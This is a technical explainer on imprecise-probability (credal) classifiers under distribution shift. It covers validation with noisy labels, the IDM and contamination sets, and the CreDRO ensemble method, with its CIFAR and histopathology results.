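One way to choose s or c is to try several values on held-out validation data. This can work even when both the training and validation labels contain random errors. Suppose there are two classes and a fifth of the validation labels are reversed at random. A classifier that is right on 90% of cases will agree with 74% of those labels, and one that is right on 80% will agree with 68%. The better classifier still scores higher, but the gap narrows from ten points to six, so a reliable choice requires more validation data. Systematic errors are harder to handle, because validation would favour the classifier that reproduces them.

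Validation does not help choose the set's width for shifted data if the validation data come from the same source as the training data. A hospital that tunes c on its own patients will choose a value that suits them, but it will have no evidence that the value suits patients at another hospital. With labelled examples from the other hospital, it could tune c properly, but it could also use them to retrain the classifier.

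Robustness values avoid this problem if the user only needs to rank the predictions. But a hospital cannot use a ranking to work out how many diagnoses need review after the shift.

### Why large samples give no protection against shift

The IDM's intervals and the boxes of class means shrink with more data because they come from sets of priors, and data gradually outweigh any prior in those sets. Suppose 30% of the training patients in a leaf have a disease, but 40% of similar patients at a new hospital have it. The IDM interval includes 0.4 only if the leaf holds at most six patients at s = 1, or twelve at s = 2. In a leaf of 1,000 patients, the upper bound is 0.301, and the credal classifier gives no more protection against the shift than a precise one. Credal sets based on sampling error have the same problem because they also become narrow in large samples. These narrow sets correctly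 reflect how well the training population is known, but the new patients come from a different population.

A contamination set keeps its width. If another distribution can replace a share ε of the leaf's class probabilities, the upper probability of the disease is 0.3 + 0.7ε. It reaches 0.4 at ε = 1/7, however many patients the leaf contains. With two classes, a classifier that uses this set returns a single label only when

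(1 − ε)p ≥ (1 − ε)(1 − p) + ε,

where p is the learned probability of the more common class. This simplifies to p ≥ 1/(2(1 − ε)), or about 0.583 for ε = 1/7. A precise classifier that abstains whenever its highest probability is below 0.583 would make exactly the same decisions. For two classes, a credal set of constant width is therefore just another way to choose a rejection threshold, though it does connect that threshold to a specific amount of shift.

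### Credal ensembles built from assumed shifts

*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) builds the set from several assumptions about how the test data might differ from the training data. Its method, CreDRO, trains an ensemble of neural networks. Networks that differ only in their random starting values may all agree on an object's class even when that prediction would be unreliable under shift.

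Distributionally robust optimisation trains a model to do well on the worst distribution in some set instead of on the training distribution. CreDRO considers every reweighting of the N training examples in which the weights add up to N and no weight exceeds 1/δ. The worst of these puts all the weight on the share δ of examples with the highest losses. Each network is therefore trained as follows:

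1. Calculate the loss for every example in a batch, for instance 128 images.
2. Keep the share δ with the highest losses.
3. Update the network using only those examples.

The first network uses δ = 0.5 and the last uses δ = 1, which is ordinary training. With five networks, the values are 0.5, 0.625, 0.75, 0.875 and 1. For a new object, the lowest and highest probabilities the networks give to each class become the bounds of the credal set. The difference between the set's upper and lower entropy measures the epistemic uncertainty.

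The main test was whether networks trained on CIFAR-10 were more uncertain about images from other collections. The table shows the results for ensembles of 20 networks on CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of different objects. The score is the percentage chance that a random CIFAR-100 image gets a higher uncertainty than a random CIFAR-10 image.

| Training | Uncertainty from averaged ensemble | Uncertainty from credal set |
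|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.6 | 91.6 |
| With assumed shifts | 91.6 | 92.5 |

Training on hard examples and using the credal set each add about one point. The training also raises the accuracy of the networks' averaged prediction on the original task, CIFAR-10, from 95.7% to 96.4%. Part of the improvement may therefore come from better networks rather than from a better description of possible shifts.

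The amount of assumed shift hardly affects the results. With five networks, raising the lowest δ from 0.5 to 0.9 left the score for CIFAR-100 at 91.4 and changed the results for the other datasets by less than one point. The paper attributes this to the range of values within each ensemble. Users therefore do not have to set δ carefully. However, at 0.9 the networks discard at most a tenth of each batch, so the assumed shifts are much milder than at 0.5. If both settings work equally well, users cannot infer from δ how much shift the credal set can withstand.

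Wrong labels could be a particular problem for CreDRO, because mislabelled examples often have high losses. If 20% of the labels are wrong and all of those examples are in the harder half of the batch, they make up 40% of what the first network learns from. The paper argues that wrong labels give erratic losses and so are unlikely to dominate the selection. In its tests with five networks, 20% wrong labels reduced CreDRO's score on CIFAR-100 from 91.4 to 83.6, but an ordinary ensemble with a credal set did worse, at 81.7. On a collection of clothing images, an earlier credal ensemble scored 93.3 and CreDRO scored 89.8.

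In a more realistic test, the networks were trained on tissue images from three hospitals with scanners from one manufacturer and tested on images from two others with different scanners. When the researchers rejected the images with the highest epistemic uncertainty first, CreDRO had the best accuracy-rejection curve. The earlier credal ensemble became less accurate on the remaining images as more were rejected, so under this shift it tended to give higher uncertainty scores to images it classified correctly. Like CreDRO, it trains on hard examples, but it assumes the same amount of shift for every network.

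CreDRO can only reweight existing training examples, so it covers a shift in which patients who were rare in the training data become common. It does not directly cover a new scanner whose colours appear in no training image, although the tissue test suggests that it can still help there. The same idea could work for a random forest, by giving hard examples more weight when growing some of the trees. A wide range of weights might then keep the trees' predictions different even in a large dataset, where intervals based on leaf counts would be narrow.
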